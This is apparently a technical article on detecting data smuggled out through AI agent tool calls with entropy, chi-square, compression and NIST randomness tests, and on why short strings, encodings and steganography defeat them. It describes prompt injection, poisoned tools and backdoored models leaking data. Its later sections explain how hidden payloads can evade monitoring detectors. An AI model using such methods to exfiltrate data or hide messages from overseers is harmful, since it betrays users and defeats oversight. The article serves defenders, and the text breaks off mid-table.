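# What statistical randomness tests can and cannot reveal about data smuggled in agent tool calls

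## Tool calls, hidden data and the job of a detector

Statistical randomness tests measure how closely data resembles the output of a chance process, such as a long run of coin tosses. Security teams use them to look for stolen data leaving a network, because compressed or encrypted files look far more random than ordinary writing. AI agents create another way for data to leave. They work by sending structured requests to other programs, many of which belong to outside companies, and a request can carry data that its recipient has no right to.

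### What an agent sends

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts an AI model, acts on each output, for instance by calling a function with inputs the model chose, and puts the result into the next prompt. These functions are the agent's tools, which may search the web, query a database or send email. A tool call is the structured request to run a tool, made up of the tool's name and a set of arguments.

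Many products format these requests according to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic popularised from November 2024. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) traces a call through a travel assistant. The user types a request into an application, which passes it to a language model. The model interprets the request and generates a call. A client library turns the call into a protocol message and sends it to a server. The server matches it to a registered tool, which runs and returns a result along the same path.

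Suppose a user asks an agent to send a supplier a signed order form. The agent might produce a call like this one, simplified for reading:

```
tool:         send_email
arguments:
  to:         orders@example.com
  subject:    Signed order form
  body:       Hello Maria, here is the signed form. Could you
              confirm the delivery date?
  thread_id:  7c9e41d2-58ab-4f06-9b3d-e2a8705c1f64
  attachment: order.pdf
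              JVBERi0xLjcKJeLjz9MK... (thousands more characters)
```

This call contains no stolen data, yet it includes both very orderly and very random-looking strings. The body is free text with the letter frequencies of English. The thread identifier is a label that a program generated at random so that no two conversations would share one. The attachment is a PDF file, most of it already compressed. Because the call is a text message, the agent's software has rewritten the file's bytes as letters, digits and a few punctuation marks.

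### How data leaves through a call

Exfiltration means moving data out of a system to someone not entitled to it. The non-profit organisation MITRE keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, *ATLAS* (2026), which has had an entry for "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation" since September 2025. The entry covers tools that can write or send something. An adversary gets such a tool to run with sensitive information in its input parameters, and the call delivers that information to an inbox, document or server the adversary controls, as part of what looks like a legitimate action. That action could be sending an email, editing a document, updating a customer record or generating an image. MITRE grades the technique "Realized", which ranks above "Demonstrated" and "Feasible". The data a request carries is its payload, and the smuggled part is the hidden payload.

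An agent can make such a call because of something it read. Language models take in instructions and data through the same channel, so a web page or an incoming email can contain text that the model treats as a command. This is called prompt injection. NIST calls it indirect when the text comes from a third party rather than the user, who is often the one harmed. In one of NIST's examples, a model inside an email program forwards certain messages to an attacker's inbox. The attacker only needs access to something the agent will read.

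The tool itself may also steal the data. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* describes attackers who compromise a tool that an agent already uses, by changing its description or parameters or by adding hidden logic. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies tools whose code is malicious from the start. Such a tool runs with the agent's privileges, so it can usually read the files that hold the agent's memory and the user's passwords, and it can send them out itself. The call that starts the tool may contain only the name of a city. The tool sends the stolen data afterwards, in its own traffic, so a test of the call's arguments cannot detect the theft.

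An agent may also leak data because its model was tampered with. Developers often build on models that someone else trained, and NIST cites research in which malicious behaviour planted in a model survived later fine-tuning and safety training. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) showed that a model altered in this way can send out a user's stored information through its tool calls.

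In all of these cases, the agent's written answer to the user can look normal. *Silent Egress* (2026) criticizes safety evaluations that inspect only a model's text for this reason, and its experiments used observed network traffic to determine what had leaked. Some leaks also have no payload in the usual sense. A covert channel carries information through something not meant to carry messages, such as the timing of requests, and a test that examines only the contents of each request will miss data sent this way.

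### Encoding, compression and encryption

People often use these three words loosely, but the operations leave data looking quite different.

Encoding rewrites data in another alphabet, without a secret key. Hexadecimal has 16 symbols and writes each byte as two of them. Base64 has 64 and writes every three bytes as four characters. The word "password" becomes `70617373776f7264` in hexadecimal and `cGFzc3dvcmQ=` in Base64. Both look like noise to a person, but anyone can reverse them, and much of the original regularity survives. For example, the double "s" appears as `7373` in the hexadecimal version. Zhang and Pei describe Base64 as light obfuscation that provides no cryptographic confidentiality. When a long English text is encoded in Base64, its characters occur more evenly than in the original, but less evenly than if the data were random.

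Compression shortens data by removing repetition, and it needs no key. The better the compressor, the fewer patterns remain for a test to detect, so the output is close to random, although file formats leave recognisable headers and some internal structure. ZIP archives, photographs, most PDF files and current office documents are compressed, so a lot of everyday business traffic looks nearly random.

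Encryption scrambles data with a secret key. The output of a good cipher looks random to anyone without the key, regardless of the input. An encrypted customer database looks much like an encrypted file of blank lines of the same length.

A single call can also combine these operations. Tool calls are text, so compressed or encrypted bytes normally travel inside them as Base64, as the PDF did above. A test run on the characters without decoding them partly measures the encoding's alphabet, so a defender has to decode two fields before comparing their contents fairly.

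### The tests, and where a detector can stand

Three families of test recur in the research:

- An entropy test uses the counts of the symbols in a string to estimate how unpredictable those symbols are, in bits per symbol.
- A compression test runs a lossless compressor over the data and takes the size of the result as an upper estimate of the information in it.
- A distributional test, such as chi-square or Kolmogorov-Smirnov, checks whether the observed symbols or events fit a stated distribution.

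None of them depends on what the data mean or whom they belong to. What they can achieve also depends on where they run.

A detector can sit in a gateway between the agent and its tools. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gateway that intercepts each call before execution, extracts every text string from the arguments, including deeply nested ones, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. It adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. It compares the strings with 22 fixed patterns and runs no randomness tests, but an entropy or compression test at the same point could examine the full content. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends a similar check by humans, in which client programs show users a tool's inputs before sending them, to avoid malicious or accidental exfiltration. A gateway cannot control calls that bypass it or what a malicious tool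 sends out on its own. The NSA also describes MCP-aware security proxies as limited and still maturing, and advises caution when using them around sensitive data.

A detector can also stand at the network edge, where traffic leaves the organisation. The NSA recommends placing a filtering proxy there, or data-loss prevention (DLP) software, which inspects outgoing data and blocks or reports sensitive content. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), backed by six agencies from five countries, calls for DLP tuned to the behaviour of agents. The edge has an advantage over the gateway because it also covers traffic from tools that run inside the organisation.

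Its weakness is transport encryption. MCP relies on TLS, the standard encryption for web connections, to protect messages in transit. Someone who watches a TLS connection from outside can observe its destination, size and timing, but the content looks random whether or not it is harmless, so an entropy test on it is pointless. A content test therefore has to run before encryption, or at a proxy with permission to decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again. The destination is a weaker clue than it used to be, because companies now routinely send text to outside AI services. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) observes that productive use and deliberate exfiltration share the same interface and transport path. If the tool runs on another company's server, any data it sends on from there passes through neither the gateway nor the edge.

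Log review happens too late to stop a leak, but it lets an analyst compare weeks of calls and notice a change that no single call would show. This works only if the logs include the calls' arguments. The NSA asks organisations to record the exact parameters of every call, and reports that many MCP implementations log nothing or keep only minimal operational data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, part of a widely used logging standard, lists message content, including tool-call arguments, as "Opt-In", so a system on default settings may never store the strings that a randomness test would need. Complete logs are also bulky, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agent logs are often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes useful signals hard to extract.

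### How a detector goes wrong

A false positive is a legitimate item that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate items flagged. A missed detection is an item that carries a hidden payload and gets past the detector. Most tests produce a score, and the defender chooses the threshold. A stricter threshold catches more hidden payloads but also stops more legitimate work.

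In the AEGIS trial, Yuan and colleagues ran 500 harmless calls through the gateway, which flagged six, a false positive rate of 1.2%. All six were legitimate database queries whose wording resembled a known attack. The gateway also blocked all 48 attack calls, but only two of these were data-exfiltration cases, and the researchers had drawn the whole set from techniques already documented. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the gateway would catch smuggled data in general.

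The base rate, the share of all items that contain smuggled data, also matters. A trial with 48 attacks and 500 harmless calls has a far higher base rate than ordinary use is likely to have. When smuggling is rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than true ones.

Randomness tests also have a difficulty of their own. Many legitimate strings look random, so looking random does not show that a string contains stolen data. For servers that do not check who is calling, the Model Context Protocol advises developers to label a shopping basket or an open browser session with an identifier that has sufficient entropy. It suggests a UUIDv4, a standard format filled almost entirely with random digits. The agent then passes that identifier back as an ordinary argument on later calls. The sample call in OpenTelemetry's documentation, a request for the weather in Paris, has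 an identifier with 24 random-looking characters. Access keys, digital signatures and compressed attachments also often look random.

Stolen data also doesn't have to look random. The email that NIST describes, forwarded to an attacker's inbox, still has the statistics of ordinary prose. A confidential price list is a column of product names and numbers, much like a public one. In the order-form call above, an entropy test would give its highest score to the harmless PDF, and a list of customers pasted into the body would look like part of the letter.

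## What the tests calculate and how much data they need

An entropy test scores each field of a tool call, but the score depends heavily on the field's alphabet and length, so a note to a supplier can score higher than a secret key. Compression and distributional tests have similar problems, and most need far more data than a typical tool-call argument contains.

### Measured entropy

Claude Shannon defined entropy for a source whose symbol probabilities are known. A detector does not know them, so it uses the frequencies in the string instead. De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues (2020), in *EnCoD*, give the usual formula:

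```
H = − Σ fᵢ log₂ fᵢ
```

Here fᵢ is the share of the string that consists of symbol i. A string of one repeated letter scores 0 bits per symbol, and a string with four letters in equal numbers scores 2.

The score has two upper limits. An alphabet of k symbols allows at most log₂ k bits per character, which a string reaches when it contains all k symbols equally often. That is 4 bits for hexadecimal, 6 for Base64, about 6.6 for the 95 printable ASCII characters and 8 for bytes. A string of n characters also cannot score more than log₂ n, which it reaches when all its characters are different. A 32-character string therefore cannot score more than 5 bits, whatever the alphabet.

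Completely random strings usually fall somewhat below both ceilings. Their average scores follow from the formula:

| Alphabet | Ceiling | 32 characters | 256 characters | 4,096 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal | 4.00 | 3.61 | 3.96 | 4.00 |
| Base64 | 6.00 | 4.56 | 5.81 | 5.99 |
| Printable ASCII | 6.57 | 4.69 | 6.28 | 6.55 |
| Bytes | 8.00 | 4.88 | 7.17 | 7.95 |

Thirty-two random bytes, a common size for an encryption key, therefore score about 4.9 rather than 8. They would score exactly 5 if all were different, but 32 bytes form 496 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 256 chance of matching. About two pairs match on average, and each match lowers the score by a sixteenth of a bit.

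The shortfall shrinks slowly as strings get longer. For a random string of n symbols from an alphabet of k, it averages roughly (k − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits once the string is several times longer than the alphabet. For bytes, that is about 184 divided by the length. The shortfall matters when a threshold is close to the ceiling. *Why Current Statistical Approaches to Ransomware Detection Fail* (Pont, Arief and Hernandez-Castro) tested whole files with a threshold of 7.99 bits per byte. Random data averages at least that score only when it is about 18,400 bytes or longer, so an encrypted file of 4,096 bytes would normally fall below the threshold and look insufficiently random.

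The alphabet causes more trouble than the length. The single-letter frequencies of English give a little over 4 bits per character. The note to Maria in the order-form call, "Hello Maria, here is the signed form. Could you confirm the delivery date?", has 74 characters and scores 4.20. No hexadecimal string can score above 4.00, even if it holds an encrypted customer database, and a random identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits averages 3.61. A threshold of 3.5 would flag the note and most such identifiers, while a threshold of 4.5 would miss every hexadecimal string. A defender therefore needs separate thresholds for different alphabets and lengths.

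Decoding a field first only partly solves this. A 32-byte key becomes 44 characters in Base64 and scores about 4.9, against a ceiling of about 5.5 for that length. Decoding it leaves the score at about 4.9 but lowers the ceiling to 5. The detector also has no sure way to identify which strings are encoded. The word "password", for example, is valid Base64 and decodes to six meaningless bytes.

Measured entropy also doesn't depend on the order of the characters, so shuffling the letters of a novel would leave its score unchanged. The ordered string `0123456789abcdef` scores exactly 4.00, which is the maximum for hexadecimal and higher than most random strings of the same length.

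### Comparing counts with an expected distribution

A chi-square test asks how far the observed counts lie from the counts one would expect. For random bytes, each of the 256 values should make up 1/256 of the data. The test takes the difference between the observed count Nᵢ and the expected count Eᵢ for each value, squares it, divides by the expected count and adds up the results:

```
χ² = Σ (Nᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ      with Eᵢ = (length in bytes) / 256
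```

The total averages 255 for random data, which is the number of categories minus one (the degrees of freedom). Pont and colleagues used 293.25 as their cutoff because random data exceeds it only 5% of the time.

This cutoff comes from an approximation that works well only when the expected counts are large enough. The usual rule of thumb is an expected count of at least five per category, which for the 256 byte values means 5 × 256, or 1,280 bytes. Base64 text needs 320 characters if the detector treats it as an alphabet of 64 symbols, and hexadecimal text needs 80. A 32-byte sample has an expected count of only one-eighth per byte value.

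Obvious cases need less data than the rule of five suggests. The note to Maria is only 74 bytes long, but its byte counts give a chi-square score of about 1,280, more than four times the cutoff. Ordinary text leaves most of the 256 byte values unused, and no reasonable correction to the cutoff would make it look random. The rule of five matters when scores fall near the cutoff, as they often do for compressed files.

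The expected distribution has to suit the field. Base64 text uses only about a quarter of all byte values. If a detector compares it with a uniform distribution over all 256, every Base64 string of 100 characters or more scores above the 293.25 cutoff. The data then fails the randomness test because of the Base64 encoding, even if the payload is perfectly encrypted.

A very low score can also be a warning. Five copies of the values 0 to 255 in order give a chi-square of zero, because every count matches its expected value exactly. Random data is almost never that even. But any other arrangement of those bytes would give the same chi-square, just as it would give the same measured entropy.

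The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test works with quantities that have a natural order, such as the size of a request or the time since the last one. At each value, it compares the share of observations at or below that value with the share the reference distribution predicts, then takes the largest gap. With n observations, a gap of more than about 1.36/√n is significant at the 5% level. That threshold is about 0.136 for 100 requests and 0.043 for 1,000. The standard tables assume a continuous quantity and a reference distribution chosen in advance. With whole numbers such as byte values, the test rejects less often than it should, so it misses more real differences.

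The serial correlation coefficient compares each byte with the next and ranges from −1 to 1, with random data close to 0. English text often has a clear correlation because spaces have lower byte values than letters. For n random bytes, the coefficient's standard deviation is about 1/√n. Pont and colleagues treated files as random when the coefficient lay between −0.01 and 0.01. That range suits large files, but about three-quarters of random 1,000-byte strings would fall outside it. Ent, the free program they used, also checks whether the average byte is close to 127.5, and it estimates π by turning every six bytes into a point in a square and counting the share of points inside a circle.

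Counting pairs of letters reveals patterns that single-letter counts miss, such as the "u" that nearly always follows "q" in English. But there are 676 pairs of lower-case letters and 65,536 pairs of bytes, so a test would need about 330,000 bytes to have five expected occurrences of each byte pair. A detector needs much less data if it looks up how common a string's pairs are in a frequency table prepared from ordinary English. A few dozen letters can then be enough to distinguish text like "delivery address" from random letters. However, the detector needs a different table for each language and type of field, and a random but legitimate identifier looks just as unusual as a stolen one.

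### How much data any frequency test needs

Mathematicians have studied this question as uniformity testing, and their results leave little room for a test that works on shorter strings.

For an alphabet of m symbols, the total deviation ε from uniformity is the sum of the absolute differences between each symbol's true probability and 1/m. Paninski proved in *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data* (2008) that the number of sampled symbols needed to detect this deviation grows as √m/ε². The data needed therefore quadruples when the deviation is halved, but only doubles when the alphabet is four times larger.

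The square root comes from the same arithmetic as the birthday problem. Among 23 people there is about an even chance that two share a birthday, even though there are 365 days to choose from. Coincidences are rarest when all days are equally likely, so an excess of them points to an uneven distribution. Paninski's test counts the symbols that occur exactly once. In 32 random bytes, about 28 values should do so on average:

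```
N × ((m − 1) / m)^(N−1)  =  32 × (255/256)^31  ≈  28.3
```

If the source used only half of the 256 values, equally often, the average count would fall to about 25. But the count for random data varies by nearly 3 from one string to the next, so 32 bytes are too few to distinguish the two sources reliably.

This example assumes that the defender does not know which half of the byte values is missing. Detection is much easier when the defender knows what to look for. ASCII text also uses only half of the byte values, those below 128, and 32 random bytes would all fall below 128 only about once in four billion tries. Paninski's lower bound applies when the deviation could take any form. With too little data, every test fails to detect at least one distribution at distance ε.

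According to Paninski, estimating a distribution's entropy takes a number of samples roughly proportional to m, and estimating the whole distribution takes many more than m. Because the requirement for testing uniformity grows only with the square root of m, a detector that only tests whether a string is uniform can work with less data than one that must estimate entropy accurately.

The first proposed test, by Oded Goldreich and Dana Ron, counted matching pairs and was guaranteed to work with √m/ε⁴ samples, according to the survey *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023). *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (2016) later proved that the same test needs only √m/ε² samples, which is far fewer when the deviation is small. Gupta and Price (2022), in *Sharp Constants in Uniformity Testing via the Huber Statistic*, point out that counting matching pairs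 is equivalent to a chi-square test, since for a string of fixed length one score determines the other. The chi-square test is therefore close to the best possible test of symbol frequencies. When it fails to detect a deviation in a short string, the string usually does not contain enough evidence.

Gupta and Price also calculated the formula's constant factor. They measure the deviation, ε, as half of Paninski's total. For bytes and a 1% chance of either kind of error, the main term of their result is about 34/ε² bytes. If half the byte values were 20% too common and the other half 20% too rare, ε would be 0.1 and the test would need about 3,400 bytes. An imbalance of 2% would require about 340,000 bytes. These figures are rough because the theorem describes large alphabets and small deviations, but they show why a slight statistical flaw that is easy to find in a large archive cannot be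 detected in a short tool-call argument.

Chi-square is weak at very low error rates. A gateway needs such rates because examining a million strings a day at an error rate of 1% would produce 10,000 false alarms. Squaring the differences lets a single unusual count dominate the total, so extreme scores are more common than the standard approximation predicts. Gupta and Price replaced the square with a function that grows more slowly for large differences. In simulations with alphabets of 200 to 600 symbols and strings of the same length, their version made fewer errors than chi-square.

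A defender can also test whether data fits a distribution other than the uniform one. Goldreich showed that, for any fully specified distribution, this needs only a constant factor more samples than testing for uniformity. A detector could therefore compare a customer-name field with the letter frequencies of past customer names using a similar number of samples. All these results assume that the symbols are independent draws from one distribution. Letters in a sentence and bytes in most file formats don't meet that assumption, so the tests can perform better or worse on real data than the theory predicts.

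### Compression as an upper estimate

A compression test doesn't require choosing a statistic to calculate. If a lossless compressor reduces a message to 200 bytes, the message held at most 200 bytes of information, apart from what is built into the decompressor. Because the compressor uses repeated phrases as well as uneven letter counts, it can find regularities that measured entropy misses. Shuffling the letters of a novel would make it much harder to compress, even though the letter counts would stay the same.

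A message's compressed size is an upper estimate of the information it carries, so a large size does not prove that it carries much. For example, a common compressor cannot shorten a million binary digits of the constant e, although a short program can generate all of them. It also cannot shorten an encrypted file of zeros. Compression is still useful for bounding leaks through DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, because a small compressed size limits how much information a message can carry.

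The estimate is unreliable for short inputs. The gzip format adds 18 bytes of header and trailer to its output, so 32 random bytes become more than 50. The note to Maria also gets longer, because its 74 characters contain too little repetition to offset the overhead. At this scale, compressed size depends more on the file format than on the content. Subtracting the fixed overhead helps, but the compressor can save space on a pattern only after its first occurrence, and a short string has little room for repeats.

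The alphabet also affects how much encoded data compresses. A long string of random hexadecimal digits compresses to a little over half its size, because each character takes up 8 bits but carries only 4 bits of information. Random data in Base64 compresses to about three-quarters of its size. A detector that flags only incompressible text would therefore miss encrypted data in hexadecimal, which may compress about as well as some ordinary documents.

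Two NIST standards, described below, contain versions of this test that correct for some of these problems. SP 800-90B compares the compressed size of a sequence with the compressed sizes of shuffled copies, so the header affects both equally. Hill (2018) noted in *NIST Special Publication 800-90B Comments* that the standard does not fully specify how to use the compressor bzip2, so two laboratories could get different results from the same data. SP 800-22 uses a test by the cryptographer Ueli Maurer that does not produce a compressed file. It cuts the data into blocks, finds how far back each block last occurred, and averages the logarithms of these distances. Compressible data repeats sooner, which makes the average smaller. NIST recommends at least 387,840 bits, or about 48 kilobytes, for this test.

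### What the NIST suites were built for

NIST's *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (SP 800-22) is the best-known collection of randomness tests. Rukhin, Soto and colleagues (2010) wrote the current edition. It is meant for checking random number generators used in cryptography, where a predictable generator can produce keys that an attacker can guess.

Each of the 15 tests in the NIST suite checks for evidence against the assumption that the data is random. The simplest counts ones and zeros. In NIST's example, a 100-bit sequence has 42 ones and 58 zeros. Dividing the difference of 16 by the square root of the length gives 1.6. The test converts this into a P-value of about 0.11, meaning that a perfect generator would produce an imbalance at least this large about 11% of the time. The test rejects a sequence only if the P-value is below 0.01, so this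 one passes. It would have failed with at most 37 ones or at least 63.

The other tests look for long runs of the same bit, repeated templates, periodic patterns and other departures from randomness. NIST recommends at least 100 bits for the simple counts, 1,000 to search for periodic patterns and 38,912 for a test that arranges the bits in matrices. Four tests, including those for overlapping templates and linear complexity, need a million bits, which is 125,000 bytes or about 167,000 characters of Base64. A 32-byte key has 256 bits, enough for the tests that count ones, runs and simple patterns but too few for the rest.

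Below these lengths the P-values become unreliable because, as the review *Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026) explains, a test's results may no longer follow the distribution used to calculate them. *Emergence of Randomness in Temporally Aggregated Financial Tick Sequences* (2025) ran only nine of the 15 tests, because months of price data did not produce long enough strings for the others. De Gaspari and colleagues dropped the tests that needed more data than their file fragments contained and took a majority vote of the rest. *A chaotic flux cipher based on the random cubic family* (2026) reports passes on the full suite for a sequence of just 6,480 bits. That is far below the recommended minimum for at least six of the tests, so those six passes provide very little evidence about the cipher.

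A companion standard, SP 800-90B, has a narrower purpose. Sönmez Turan, Barker and colleagues (2018), in *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation*, set out how laboratories should validate the physical or system noise from which generators get their randomness. Instead of Shannon's entropy they use min-entropy, which depends only on the most likely symbol:

```
H_min = − log₂ (probability of the most likely symbol)
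```

Min-entropy measures how well an attacker could do by always guessing the most likely value, and it is never higher than Shannon entropy. In the note to Maria, the most common character is the space, which appears 12 times in 74 characters. Treating that share as a probability gives a min-entropy of 2.6 bits, compared with the Shannon entropy of 4.2 bits calculated earlier.

The standard requires at least a million samples taken directly from the noise source, then 1,000 samples from each of 1,000 restarts. Laboratories make several estimates and accept the lowest. Tool calls can't be tested this way, because nobody can restart the sender a thousand times to see what else it would have sent. Sönmez Turan and colleagues also assume that the developer understands the source and has made a good-faith effort to build a suitable one, but someone smuggling data isn't acting in good faith.

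### Criticism and NIST's current position

In *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests*, Saarinen (2022) calls the SP 800-22 suite "not just irrelevant but actively harmful" and urges NIST to withdraw it. Saarinen shows that several generators described as references in the suite's own appendix pass the tests, although attackers could predict their output or distinguish it from random data. One has an internal state of only 31 bits, small enough for an ordinary computer to search completely. Another repeats a byte at intervals of 1,024 bytes, a statistical flaw that the suite does not detect. Well-designed ciphers also pass when they run without a secret seed, even though anyone can then reproduce their output.

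*Testing the tests* documents imprecise constants, wrong example calculations and bugs in the suite's reference software. *On pseudorandom number generators* reports an experiment in which the software proved inadequate for testing generators. *Gain-Dependent Entropy Characterization of a Zener Avalanche Noise TRNG* (2026) calculates that even a perfect source has about a 14% chance of failing at least one of 15 independent tests at the 1% level, so a single failure across the whole suite is weak evidence of a flaw in the source.

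NIST largely accepts the criticism of how people use the suite. In April 2022 it decided to revise SP 800-22 rather than withdraw it, and said the revision would reject using the suite to assess cryptographic generators (NIST, 2022). It also plans to consider shorter sequences and the independence of the tests, both of which would matter to anyone testing tool calls. NIST had not started a draft at the time, and the publication page for Rukhin and colleagues still lists the 2010 edition with a notice that NIST will revise it. Saarinen notes that NIST's validation programme for cryptographic modules already relies on the SP 800-90 series instead.

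Much of this criticism is about whether the suite can show that a generator is secure, which a defender looking for encrypted data does not need to know. But the suite's failures also show that data can pass all 15 tests and still contain strong regularities, which matters both for judging generators and for detecting leaks.

### What a passed test means

Engineers use these tests to reject random number generators that fail them. For an outgoing message, passing is the suspicious result, because encrypted data should look random. The error rates therefore mean different things in the two uses.

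The 1% significance level in SP 800-22 is the chance that truly random data fails a test. Such a failure is a false alarm when testing a random number generator, but a missed detection for a leak detector that flags random-looking data, because an encrypted payload that fails the test gets through. A detector that flagged only messages that passed all 15 tests would miss about 14% of encrypted payloads, assuming that the tests are independent and the payloads are long enough.

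A defender cannot tell from the significance level how often legitimate messages will pass, so setting it to 1% does not set the false positive rate to 1%. The pass rate depends on what the messages contain, and NIST explains that it has no single value because data can be non-random in infinitely many ways. The defender can find the false positive rate only by running the test on the organisation's own legitimate traffic.

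Short strings make this worse. Suppose a source produces 55% ones, a bias that a long recording would reveal. A sequence of 100 bits from it still passes the count of ones and zeros about 93% of the time. If a generator passes only for lack of data, the engineer testing it needs more data. A leak detector using the same rule would flag the string as random, and could flag most short strings just because they are short.

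Even on long strings, passing a randomness test is weak evidence of smuggling. Suppose one attachment in 10,000 contains smuggled data in encrypted form, and 99% of those attachments pass the test, along with 20% of legitimate ones. A pass then makes smuggling about five times more likely, but about 2,000 legitimate attachments would still pass for every one that contains smuggled data.

A pass is more informative where random data is unusual. *Seeing through Network-Protocol Obfuscation* (Wang, Dyer and colleagues) studied software that disguises internet connections by making every byte look random. Most ordinary connections begin with a readable header, so the lack of one made the disguised connections detectable. By the same reasoning, a random-looking string is much stronger evidence of smuggling in a field for city names than in a field for access keys. The test calculates the same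 score for the string in both fields, so the defender has to know what belongs in each.

The main tests differ in how much data they need and in what they miss:

| Test | What it measures | Data needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured entropy | How evenly the symbols occur | Several times the alphabet size; about 18,400 random bytes to average 7.99 | Order of the symbols |
| Chi-square | Distance between observed and expected counts | 1,280 bytes, 320 Base64 characters or 80 hexadecimal digits; far more for slight deviations | Order of the symbols |
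| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Largest gap between two cumulative distributions | About 185 observations before a gap of 0.1 is significant at the 5% level | Order of the observations |
| Serial correlation | Linear relation between neighbouring bytes | About 38,000 bytes for 95% of random data to fall within ±0.01 | Non-linear and longer-range patterns |
| Letter or byte pairs | Which symbols follow which | About 330,000 bytes to count all byte pairs; a few dozen letters with a prepared table | Patterns longer than two symbols |
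| Compression | Repetition that the compressor can use | At least several hundred bytes, to outweigh headers and start-up costs | Any pattern the compressor cannot use |
| SP 800-22 | Fifteen kinds of departure from random bits | From 100 bits to a million, depending on the test | Patterns outside the tests; whether a known rule generated the data |
| SP 800-90B | Min-entropy of a noise source | A million samples and 1,000 restarts | Sources whose designers set out to deceive |

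## Hidden messages that no statistical test can separate from ordinary traffic

Longer strings and better-chosen thresholds would solve many of these problems. But if traffic with a hidden payload has exactly the same statistics as ordinary traffic, no statistical test can tell the two apart, however much data we collect. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have studied how closely a sender can match the statistics of ordinary traffic.

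### The prisoners' problem

In 1983, the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed the problem of hidden messages as a story about two prisoners who are planning an escape and can communicate only through a warden who reads every message. In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford describe a warden who puts both prisoners in solitary confinement if he finds anything encrypted. Encryption doesn't help the prisoners because it hides what a message means but makes it obvious that there is a secret. They need letters that look innocent but still carry the plan. Hiding the existence of a message in this way is called steganography.

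In a tool call, the sending prisoner is the agent, or whoever has taken control of it. The receiving prisoner is the person who reads the inbox or server where the data arrives, and the warden is the gateway. The theory usually assumes the warden knows everything about the hiding method except a secret key the prisoners share.

### Cachin's bound

Christian Cachin turned the warden's task into a statistical test. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, assumes that ordinary messages follow one probability distribution, C, and messages with hidden content follow another, S. The warden sees a message and has to decide which distribution it came from. The relative entropy between the two distributions, in bits, limits how well he can do this:

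```
D(C‖S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ ( P_C(x) / P_S(x) )
```

The sum covers every possible message x and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Cachin calls a hiding system ε-secure if the relative entropy is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero. If the system is perfectly secure, examining the messages doesn't help the warden guess whether they hide anything.

Let α be the false positive rate and β the share of hidden messages that the warden misses. Cachin proved that every detector must satisfy:

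```
α log₂ (α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂ ((1 − α) / β)  ≤  ε
```

If the warden never accuses an innocent sender, α is zero and the chance of a miss is at least 2^(−ε). This bound applies to every test, because no calculation on a message can increase the relative entropy. That includes calculating an entropy score, measuring a compressed size or running the message through a neural network.

Suppose an agent looks up weather forecasts. Half of its ordinary calls ask for Celsius and half for Fahrenheit, but calls with hidden content ask for Celsius 60% of the time. The relative entropy is:

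```
0.5 log₂ (0.5 / 0.6) + 0.5 log₂ (0.5 / 0.4)  ≈  0.029 bits
```

A detector that examines one call and never raises a false alarm must therefore miss at least 98% of the hidden messages. If the calls are independent, their relative entropies add, so the total for 100 calls is about 2.9 bits and the minimum miss rate falls to 13%.

Real detectors can do much worse than this minimum. Any sequence of 100 units could occur in ordinary traffic, so a detector with no false positives could never raise an alarm. A detector does best by counting the Celsius calls and accepting a few mistakes. Raising an alarm at 63 or more Celsius calls out of 100 gives a false positive rate of 0.6% and misses about 70% of the senders who are hiding something. With 1,000 calls, an alarm at 538 or more keeps the false positive rate below 1% and misses fewer than one such sender in 10,000. A deviation that is undetectable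 in a single call is therefore easy to find in a long log, as long as the sender keeps making it.

### Proofs that undetectable messages exist

Cachin's warden has unlimited computing power. Hopper and colleagues published a less demanding definition of security in 2002, which requires hidden messages to deceive only a warden who computes for a feasible amount of time. This warden still knows the method and the sender's earlier messages, and he may even choose the text that the sender will hide. The system is secure if he is almost exactly as likely to raise an alarm over ordinary traffic as over traffic with hidden content.

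Hopper and colleagues proved that such systems exist if and only if two conditions hold. First, there must be one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers widely believe that these exist, and much of modern cryptography depends on it. Second, the sender must be able to generate samples of ordinary traffic.

The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because Hopper and colleagues define ordinary traffic as a whole sequence of messages. Their example is network packets, whose sequence numbers normally rise by one. A sender who used only odd numbers would look suspicious even though each number is normal by itself.

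Language models make convincing samples easier to generate because software can calculate the probabilities they use to produce text. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues proved in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (2022) which procedures are perfectly secure in Cachin's sense and which of those are the most efficient. According to *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), recipients using their system sometimes recover the wrong bits, and it requires too much computation to use conveniently with a language model's full vocabulary.

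The guarantee also holds only if ordinary traffic follows the probabilities that the sender used. That is unlikely for emails that people write, but much of what an agent sends is already a model's output, so the result is more relevant to agents than to most earlier kinds of traffic. It mainly helps an attacker who controls how the model's software chooses words, which someone who has only planted instructions in a web page does not. A defender who runs the model may also be able to rerun it on the same input and compare the outputs.

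### Entropy per character and total information

Most hidden data in practice is nowhere near perfectly secure, but it can still get past an entropy threshold. A sender can lower the entropy per character by adding redundancy, which means using more characters than the information needs. The amount of information stays the same. A random 32-byte key contains 256 bits in every row of this table:

| Form of the key | Characters | Maximum bits per character |
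|---|---|---|
| Base64, without padding | 43 | 6.0 |
| Hexadecimal | 64 | 4.0 |
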